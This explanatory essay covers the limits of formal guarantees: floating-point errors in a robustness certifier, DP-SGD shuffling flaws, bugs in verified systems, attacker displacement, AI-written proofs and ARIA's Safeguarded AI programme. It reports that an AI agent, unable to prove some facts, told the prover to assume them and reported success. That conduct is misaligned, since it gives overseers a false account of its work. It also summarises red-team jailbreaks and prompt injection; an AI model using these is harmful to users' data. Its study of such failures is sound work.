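The Lipschitz certificates described earlier usually overestimate how fast a network's scores can change, so they might by chance leave enough slack to absorb rounding errors. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested this on a certifier by James Tobler and colleagues. That certifier calculates with exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof of soundness, but the proof assumes that the network also uses exact numbers, and the three networks tested ran in 32-bit arithmetic.

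For these ordinarily trained networks, Murray found false certificates only at tiny radii, collecting 30 for each network at l2 radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. A search around every certified test image found none at the radii for which the networks were trained and tested, such as 0.3 for MNIST. Murray concludes that the certifier is sound in practice here, but only because the rounding errors happen to be very small, which the certifier never checks.

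An adversary who sets the network's parameters can make those errors large. Murray added a million to every neuron in the MNIST network's last hidden layer and adjusted the output layer to subtract the effect. With exact numbers, this leaves the scores almost unchanged, and the Lipschitz constant stays the same because it does not depend on added constants. But 32-bit floating-point numbers just above a million are 0.0625 apart, so a value of 0.53 becomes 1,000,000.5 after the addition and 0.5 after the subtraction. Further errors accumulate as the output layer adds up the inflated values.

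The altered network still classified 98.33% of the test digits correctly, compared with 98.40% before. The certifier issued certificates for 9,549 of the 10,000 images. Murray showed that at least 24 of these were false by finding, for each, another image within the radius that the network classified differently. The same alteration produced 204 false certificates for Fashion MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, and 370 for CIFAR-10, or 7.9% of the certificates issued for that dataset. The search can overlook false certificates, so the true numbers may be higher.

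If the certifier ignores rounding, a dishonest supplier can arrange for some of the certificates to be false, which weakens the protection they give a client such as the bank described earlier.

### The repair and its cost

A running network has no Lipschitz constant, because rounding can move a score by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray therefore keeps the constant L of the exact network and limits the rounding errors separately. For every input x′ within distance ε of x,

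computed margin at x′ ≥ computed margin at x − E₁ − Lε − E₂.

E₁ is the most that rounding can change the margin at x, and E₂ is the most it can change the margin anywhere in the ball. The certifier approves x only if the right-hand side is positive. In the two-unit network from earlier, the margin was 0.5 and L was 2, so the certified radius was 0.25. If E₁ and E₂ were both 0.01, the radius would fall to 0.24. The certifier must also show that no number in the calculation becomes too large for the format.

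Some inputs that passed the old check fail the new one. The table gives the share of test inputs with a certificate. For the last column, the developer also runs the network in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment and replaces part of the worst-case bound with the differences measured in that run.

| Network | Ignoring rounding | Allowing for rounding | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
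| Fashion MNIST | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS (particle physics data) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST (62 classes of handwritten characters) | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST (47 classes) | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

CIFAR-10 loses far more than the others because rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers being rounded. The overall size of a CIFAR-10 input is about 207 times the certified radius. For EMNIST with 62 classes, the ratio is only 35, and that network loses about one percentage point, although its hidden layers are the same sizes as those of the CIFAR-10 network.

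The new certifier rejected every false certificate that Murray had found and approved nothing on the altered networks. It also approved nothing for any network that used 16-bit arithmetic, which is a serious limitation because developers often run large models at 16 bits or fewer.

### Private training that departs from its proof

Even the guarantee of differential privacy, which covers every attacker, can fail if the training code does something that the proof does not describe.

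The usual proof for private training assumes Poisson sampling, in which the program decides independently at every step whether to include each record. Many programs instead shuffle the dataset and split it into equal batches, which is faster on modern hardware. Shuffling uses every record exactly once per pass through the data, whereas under Poisson sampling a record has about a 37% chance of missing all the steps that would make up a pass. Shuffling therefore leaves an attacker less uncertain. In *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) observe that developers commonly shuffle but report the ε for Poisson sampling, and prove that the privacy guarantees of the two methods can differ substantially.

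Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, measured the gap with privacy audits. In an audit, someone trains many models, some with a chosen record and some without, and tries to tell them apart. Differential privacy implies that

share of correct detections ≤ e^ε × share of false alarms + δ.

If ε is 1, an auditor who raises a false alarm 1% of the time can detect the record at most about 2.7% of the time. If an auditor with the same false-alarm rate detects it 30% of the time, and the difference is too large to be chance, then ε is at least 3.4.

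For one classifier of clothing pictures with a claimed ε of 1.0, the audit found a lower bound of 3.46 when each batch contained 100 records. At an ε of 1.0, seeing the model can multiply an attacker's odds by at most 2.7, but at 3.46 the limit is about 32. With batches of 1,000, the lower bound was 0.96, which is consistent with the claim. In the worst cases, the measured ε was about four times the claimed one.

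Two variations on shuffling leaked more. For a claimed ε of 0.1, the audit gave 0.29 when the program shuffled only partially, and 1.00 when it formed the batches before shuffling them. Annamalai and colleagues found these variations in 2.6% of the public code repositories they examined. Those repositories were for ordinary training, so the figure does not measure how common the flaw is in private models.

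The gaps often appeared only with small batches and fairly strong attackers. They still matter because, as the researchers point out, differential privacy is supposed to hold for all settings and against worst-case adversaries.

### Privacy software with errors

Besides deliberate shortcuts such as shuffling, privacy software contains ordinary mistakes. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) describes a published refinement of private training that accidentally changed the step protecting the records. The audit showed that the method was far less private than claimed at every setting tested. An older audit method had detected the problem only where the claimed ε was small.

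Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, examined 12 open-source privacy libraries and found 13 violations that affect their guarantees. They say the basic methods for adding noise are rarely at fault. Most violations come from the code that connects these methods, for example when a program underestimates how much one record can change a result and so adds too little noise.

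One auditing tool runs a program on a dataset and records the output of every noise-adding step. It then runs the program on a dataset that differs in one record, but replaces the output of each noise-adding step with the recorded one. Any code that is supposed to depend only on those outputs should now behave identically, so a difference reveals a leak and its location. An ordinary audit examines only the final result, so the developer can't use it to find which part to fix.

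Like other tests, an audit cannot prove that a claim is correct. According to *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026), a lower bound above the claimed ε is evidence that the claim is wrong. A lower bound below it may mean that the claim is right, or that the auditor used a weak attack. Thorough audits can require hundreds or thousands of training runs, according to *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025). Single-run methods need less computation but may give looser bounds.

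### Where verified systems fail

Outside machine learning, researchers have studied what goes wrong in programs that do have machine-checked proofs. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that keep copies of data consistent across several computers. They found 16 bugs:

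- 11 were in the shim layer, the code that connects the verified program to the network, the disk and the rest of the computer.
- 3 were in the verification tools.
- 2 were in specifications.

The researchers found no bugs in the protocols that the developers had proved correct, although they spent more than eight months on the study and looked specifically for protocol bugs. Well-established systems without proofs have many such bugs, so the proofs evidently worked. The bugs that the researchers did find were concentrated at the boundary of the verified code, in parts typically only a few hundred lines long.

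One shim-layer bug resembled SQL injection. Verdi's server used line breaks to separate commands but did not check for them in client input, so a client could hide a second command inside the first. Another bug crashed the server if one computer fell more than 500,000 requests behind. The crash occurred in code generated from a verified program, but the proof did not cover memory use.

The sample is small, and all three systems were research prototypes. Fonseca and colleagues also did not search the operating system, the core of the verifier or the hardware, so the count may exclude failures there.

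### What a proof still trusts

The trusted computing base of a running system is everything that must be correct for a proof to apply to that system. The table lists its main parts, with an example of each.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Axioms | Murray's proofs rest on 16, ten of them about how much a matrix can stretch a vector |
| Verification tools | An interruption at the wrong moment could make IronFleet's tools accept an incorrect program |
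| Translation from code to model | Training code shuffles, while the model samples independently |
| Compiler and libraries | A library Chapar used could keep part of a failed message and send it with the next one |
| Hardware and numerical software | TensorFlow replaces extremely small 32-bit numbers with zero, while Murray's main theorem assumes that it keeps them |
| Statement of the theorem | IronFleet's specification did not require the server to ignore duplicate requests |

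Mistakes in verification tools can be especially hard to notice. Anyone can check a reported counterexample by running the network on it, but there is no comparable check for a false proof. *Testing Neural Network Verifiers* (2024) points out that the problems in the annual verification competition came without known answers, so when no tool found a counterexample, nobody could be sure that the tools reporting a proof were right. The paper offers test problems with hidden counterexamples, so any tool that reports a proof for one of them must be wrong.

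### Gaps that more proof can close

Several of these gaps are ordinary technical problems. Murray's theorem closes most of the gap caused by rounding, at least for small networks in 32-bit arithmetic. Its error bound holds for any order in which a machine adds the products, which removes one of the triggers that Szász and his co-authors used, but the machine-checked version covers only one order. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting a network's values to multiples of a fixed step, so that rounding to the nearest step removes the errors.

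Developers of private training can close the sampling gap by making the code sample independently, which is slower, or by reporting a guarantee proved for shuffling, though researchers do not yet know how to calculate a tight one. Using a verified compiler, such as CompCert, removes much of the compiler from the trusted base. Verified code for sending and receiving messages would have prevented five of the 11 shim-layer bugs.

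Murray's own certifier still has such a gap. The theory has a machine-checked proof, but the program that produced the results is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. Its calculations for exact arithmetic match those of the earlier verified certifier on three networks, and Murray audited the rest by hand. Generating the program automatically from the proof would close the gap, but nobody has done this.

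### Gaps that remain

Each of these additions shrinks the trusted base, but none can eliminate it. A proof about a compiler relies on a model of the processor, and a proof about the processor's design relies on the factory having built the chip to that design. Engineers can test the physical machine and measure how often it fails, but a theorem can only describe a model of it, as Spectre showed for the seL4 kernel.

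A proof can show that a program meets its specification, or that the specification implies some further property, but it cannot show that the specification captures what people want. What they want is not a formal statement until someone writes it down.

Fonseca and colleagues recommend testing specifications by deliberately introducing bugs into the program and checking whether verification still succeeds. They changed seven lines of IronFleet so that it no longer ignored duplicate requests, and it still passed. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not regard this behaviour as part of the property they had set out to prove, and they added a comment to the code to say so. Someone relying on the words "formally verified" might easily have assumed that the proof covered duplicate requests.

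AI tools make proofs easier to write, but they do not remove the need for this kind of checking. Murray developed the machine-checked proofs with Claude Code and ChatGPT, then audited the definitions, the axioms and the statements of the main theorems. The proof checker could catch a faulty step anywhere else, but it would have accepted a valid proof even if the theorem was the wrong one.

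## Whether attackers who are shut out stop or go elsewhere

Even if a proof covers the right attacks and the running program matches it, the fifth premise can still fail. It holds that the guarantee is affordable and that attackers whom it shuts out do not simply go elsewhere. Whether that is enough to end an arms race depends on what people mean by ending one:

- Nobody attacks the system successfully again.
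- Nobody succeeds again with one kind of attack.
- Neither side can do better by changing its method.

A theorem about a class of attacks cannot guarantee the first outcome, because attackers may use attacks outside that class. It guarantees the second by definition if it holds for the running system. The third is a question for game theory and is compatible with many successful attacks.

### An equilibrium between attack and defence

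Pal and Vidal (2020), in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, looked for conditions under which neither side can gain by switching methods. In their game, an attacker and a defender each add a change to the same input of a two-class classifier at the same time. Each change can have an l2 norm of at most ε. The attacker wins if the two changes together flip the classifier's answer, and otherwise the defender wins.

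The attacker can choose a different change for each input. The defender must use the same change, or the same random mixture of changes, for every input, because a real defender who receives an altered input doesn't know the original or its label.

Pal and Vidal prove that the attacker's best method is to move every input by ε straight towards the boundary between the classes. The defender's best method is a form of randomised smoothing that picks its change from those that protect the largest share of inputs. The two methods form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by switching while the other keeps the same method.

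Suppose the boundary is a straight vertical line, ε is 0.1, and there are four equally common inputs. On each side of the line, one input is 0.05 away and one is 0.3 away. Without a defence, the attacker can push both near inputs across the line and so succeeds on 50% of inputs. If the defender shifts everything 0.1 to the right, the near input on the right becomes safe, because it is now 0.15 from the line, but the near input on the left crosses it. The far inputs are safe either way. Shifting everything to the left has the opposite effect. At equilibrium, where neither side can do better, the attacker's success rate is therefore 25%.

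With other data, the best shift may protect every input or none. If it protects none, the game is still in equilibrium even though the attacker wins every time, so an arms race may end in this sense with the defender losing.

The result also assumes that both sides know each other's strategy and the full distribution of the data, that they have the same limit ε, and that the boundary is effectively flat within 2ε of every input. Pal and Vidal relax the assumption about the data by showing how to estimate the best shift from a sample. In their tests on pairs of MNIST digits, this defence raised approximate accuracy under the equilibrium attack from 53.3% to 71.2%.

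The most important condition here is that players can only add small changes to inputs. If the attacker can also rotate the image or phone an employee, the theorem no longer rules out a better strategy for the attacker.

### The displacement argument

Critics of the fifth premise can argue as follows:

1. A proof closes one route to the attacker's goal.
2. The attacker wants the goal, such as money or someone's files, and doesn't care about the route.
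3. The attacker therefore takes the cheapest route that is still open.
4. If that route costs less than the goal is worth, the attack goes ahead, and total harm may not fall.

Suppose a fraudulent loan is worth £1,000 to an attacker, who can get it either by altering a scanned document so that a classifier misreads it or by lying to a bank employee over the phone. The bank then gets a certificate guaranteeing that the classifier won't misread the altered scan.

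| Cost of altering the scan | Cost of the phone call | Effect of the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| £200 | £50 | None, because attackers were already phoning |
| £50 | £200 | Attackers switch, and their profit falls from £950 to £800 |
| £50 | £1,200 | Attackers give up |

Even in the middle case, the certificate would deter someone who stood to gain only £150. It would also stop an attacker who knows how to alter scans but is a poor liar, so the second step of the argument is not true of everyone.

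### What real attackers do

The evidence suggests that the case in the first row of the table is common. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They also examined data from a security company whose detector looks for phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for 9,000 pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. In a smaller group that might have been deliberate evasion, the researchers found decades-old tricks, such as cropping, masking or stretching a company's logo.

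This sample could miss some attacks, because a good gradient attack might have made the detector confidently wrong instead of unsure. Apruzzese and colleagues are also more cautious than their paper's title suggests. At the end of their slides, they ask again whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews attacks that others had described as real, mostly from a list kept by the research organisation MITRE. Some would not have achieved anything a real attacker wanted, and academics carried out others without malice. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) says there is no evidence that anyone has used gradients to evade a network intrusion detector, but it still cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so it adds no independent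 support.

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker could try random changes and keep the best instead of computing gradients. A norm-ball certificate would defeat either method. Cropping or stretching a logo is a bigger problem for these proofs, because the result usually lies far outside any ball that researchers can certify.

Microsoft's red team attacked more than 100 of the company's AI products to find weaknesses. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) write that basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. One model usually refused to help with illegal activities when asked in text, but often complied when the request was written across an image. In another operation, the team used prompts in a less common language to discover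 a system's internal functions, then used a prompt injection to generate a script that called those functions, and ran it to extract private data. A certificate for small pixel changes would have stopped neither attack. Because the attackers were testers imitating criminals, the results show which routes work but not which ones criminals choose.

Researchers have collected little of the information needed to fill in a table like the one above for real systems. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences. Only three gave any cost in dollars, and none counted human labour. Most measured an attacker's effort by the number of queries, which can be misleading. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team needed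 608 and submitted first. An attacker with little time might well prefer the third-place team's method.

### Ciphers that attackers go around

Encryption has a much longer record than machine learning. Adi Shamir, a co-inventor of RSA, made it one of his principles that attackers will bypass cryptography rather than break it. Threatpost's *Fully Secure Systems Don't Exist* reports that he later told a security conference this was still true. The attack on WPA2 fits his principle, since it left the cipher unbroken.

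This supports the displacement argument, because attackers did go elsewhere, but the new route was worse for them. They had to attack particular devices, programs or people, often one at a time, whereas breaking a cipher would have let them read every message that relied on it. The WPA2 attacker, for example, had to get between one device and its access point.

### What a closed route is worth

The reply to the displacement argument is that a class of attacks ruled out by a proof stays ruled out, unless the proof relied on a hardness assumption that later fails. No heuristic defence achieves this permanence, which frees the defender to work on the remaining attacks.

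The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has built a funding programme on this advantage. Its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), argues that proofs can replace the "cat-and-mouse game" with a situation that favours defenders. The claim is limited to "pure cyber", meaning attacks that work by sending data to a program. A footnote excludes social engineering, badly configured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels.

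*From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a piece in SoTA Letters by the programme's director, Nora Ammann, cites a project run by the US defence research agency DARPA from 2012 to 2017 as evidence that such proofs can hold. The project's teams built formally verified flight-control software, including software for a manned helicopter, and expert red teams could not break it.

ARIA estimates that pure cyber attacks account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, and that a robust solution would be worth on the order of a trillion pounds a year or more. The second estimate assumes that all of this harm would be avoided. If half of the attackers turned to phishing and did the same damage, the benefit would be half as large. In a footnote, ARIA makes the more modest claim that closing the software routes would let defenders concentrate on the others and would raise the overall cost of a successful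 attack. This claim holds even if some attackers switch to phishing.

The remaining routes may get easier for other reasons. Bullwinkel and colleagues connected a language model to speech software and built an automated scammer that could hold a spoken conversation with a victim. The system was only a demonstration, but a proof about a bank's software would not stop a scam of this kind.

### Who pays

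Attackers who are shut out may change victims instead of methods. If one bank certifies its classifier, fraudsters may move to a bank that has not, and some of the fraud the first bank avoids then falls on the second. The burden of certification is also spread unevenly, since developers pay for the proof while users of the certified model put up with more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

Verifying a component that many systems share avoids some of this displacement. A verified operating system or browser could protect thousands of organisations and leave attackers fewer easy victims. But no single user has much reason to pay for verification that everyone else can use for free, which is an argument for public funding.

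### Proofs written by AI

For ordinary software, the work required for proofs used to be a sufficient objection to the fifth premise. Kleppmann (2025) reports in *Prediction* that, as of 2009, proving the seL4 kernel's 8,700 lines of code correct had taken 20 person-years, or about half a working day per line.

In 2026, two MIT researchers used AI agents to verify xv6, a small teaching operating system with a 6,657-line kernel. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, report that this took 102 days, including building the proof framework. If both worked every day, that is about 0.03 person-days per line, roughly a sixteenth of the figure for seL4. The comparison is crude because the two theorems cover different things. The researchers also had to supply the overall plan, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as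 long as their paper.

The proof is about the compiled kernel running on a detailed model of a processor, so nobody has to trust the compiler. It covers interrupts, power failures and several processor cores working at once. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, including one that could make the processor run leftover instructions from an earlier program that had used the same memory.

The agents wrote nearly 1.3 million lines for the proof checker Rocq. People don't need to read the proofs, but they do need to check what the main theorem means, which involves about 4,600 lines of definitions and a 21,000-line processor model. The theorem limits what the system may output but does not guarantee that it outputs anything. It also does not rule out data leaking between processes, so an attacker who wants that data may still be able to get it.

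Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, gives a closer comparison from the German security company secunet. AI agents implemented FrodoKEM, a method for agreeing on encryption keys that should withstand quantum computers, and proved that the program had no run-time errors. This took about six hours of human supervision, whereas a junior developer had needed about six weeks for a comparable job. Philipp estimates that the agents reduced human working time by a factor of 20 to 40, depending on whether one counts review and preparation, but warns that the estimate rests on a single case.

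Several of Philipp's programs contained mistakes that the proofs did not catch. In one, an agent swapped two fields when calculating a key for SSH, a standard for secure remote login. Every proof succeeded because nobody had specified the order of the fields, but the first encrypted message to another SSH program failed. Another time, an agent could not prove some facts about its code, so it told the prover to assume them and reported success. Philipp noticed this during review.

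*Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026) describes two machine-checked proofs of about 2,000 lines each, which cost $139 and $140 in model use. Human reviewers spent their time checking whether the definitions and theorems matched the original paper, as Murray did with the certifier described earlier. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) similarly observes that generative AI has changed how much work it takes to produce proofs but has not, by itself, changed how much work it takes to trust them.

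### Whether cheaper proofs favour the defender

AI also makes attacks easier, including attacks on software other than machine-learning models. ARIA's call mentions that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and that Claude Mythos Preview found one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Ammann argues in the letter that better bug-finding helps both sides about equally, but that defenders must also distribute each repair, which gives attackers time. A program proved free of a class of bugs before release needs no repairs for bugs of that class.

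This gives the defender an advantage only if someone has written the right specification. ARIA cites a benchmark in which AI models were given more than 12,000 formal specifications and had to write programs with proofs. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in one proof language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. But they didn't have to write the specifications, which is the part of the work where AI has saved the least effort.

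Old software is a further obstacle. The Linux kernel is thousands of times larger than xv6 and changes every day, and each change to verified code may require new proofs. Organisations also have to install the verified version. For large neural networks, the labour of writing proofs was never the main problem. AI agents can write better verifiers, but a network that is not robust cannot be certified as robust.

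### Widening the proof to the world outside

ARIA expects attackers to move to the layers below the verified code, such as the compiler and the processor, and wants to extend proofs to those layers. A more ambitious response is to extend proofs to cover every way a system could cause harm.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, call this family of approaches guaranteed safe AI. It has three components:

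- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the outside world.
- A **safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or a bound on the probability that it does not.

The specification for an AI system that designs medicines might limit how dangerous a proposed molecule can be. To check a molecule against that limit, the verifier needs a model of what the molecule would do in a human body. Even a perfect model of physics would not be enough without facts about human cells.

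Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom. Models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved consistent with the laws of physics rank higher still. The top level uses no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world. A guarantee at that level can't omit anything, but few useful statements about harm are true in every possible world.

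### The objection that a model can leave things out

A world model has the same weakness as a threat model, since the people who build it can only include what they think of. The 2005 proof about WPA2 modelled one short exchange between two machines, and still left out the moment when a device installs its key. A model of a city or an economy would omit far more. Displacement would then continue at a larger scale, with attackers, or the AI system itself, finding harmful actions whose effects the model does not represent.

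Dalrymple and colleagues consider a version of this objection, that the world may be too complex to model accurately, and give three replies. The first is that the model should include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system with a proof for n steps will meet its specification with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

For 1,000 steps, this is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but 37% if ε is one in a thousand. Someone still has to justify the value of ε, and the error rate measured in ordinary use may be far lower than the rate under attack, because an adversary looks for situations where the model is wrong.

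Their second reply is that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which would mean that sufficiently accurate models of the world are possible. This does not show that people could understand and check such a model. The paper itself questions whether a model of human behaviour can be both accurate and interpretable. It suggests allowing each person in the model a set of possible behaviours and finding a proof that holds for all of them. That set is an adversary class, so someone again has to decide what belongs in it. An attacker may need to find only one omission, which is much easier than modelling the world.

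The third reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is the most convincing of the three, because people can criticise and test written assumptions. It is a good reason to prefer a proof whose world model is stated to one whose world model is not, but the guarantee can still fail if an assumption is false.

### Where this work stands in 2026

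ARIA's £59 million programme began in 2024 under Dalrymple to try to put guaranteed safe AI into practice. The original plan was to demonstrate AI systems with mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy and medicine, and to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers".

The plan has since narrowed. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann explains that AI had progressed faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI models and moved its £18 million to tools for writing and checking proofs. The programme's first application area is now cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, rapid progress had also disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not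 become openly available. Dalrymple has become a technical adviser.

The programme still funds theory for modelling physical and uncertain systems, and its longer list of possible applications includes power grids and epidemics. But its main demonstrations now concern software and hardware, where ARIA believes people can fully describe the ways an attacker can reach a system. Eight projects have received £22 million to produce proofs for production software and hardware, on subjects ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices.

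The call for proposals also included a separate red team with full access to the verified systems. In each eight-week cycle, the developers have six weeks to build and verify something, the red team has one week to break it, and the last week is for review. ARIA wants to test systems that already have proofs because the specification may be incomplete, the threat model may omit real attack paths, and some of the trusted parts may fail in use.
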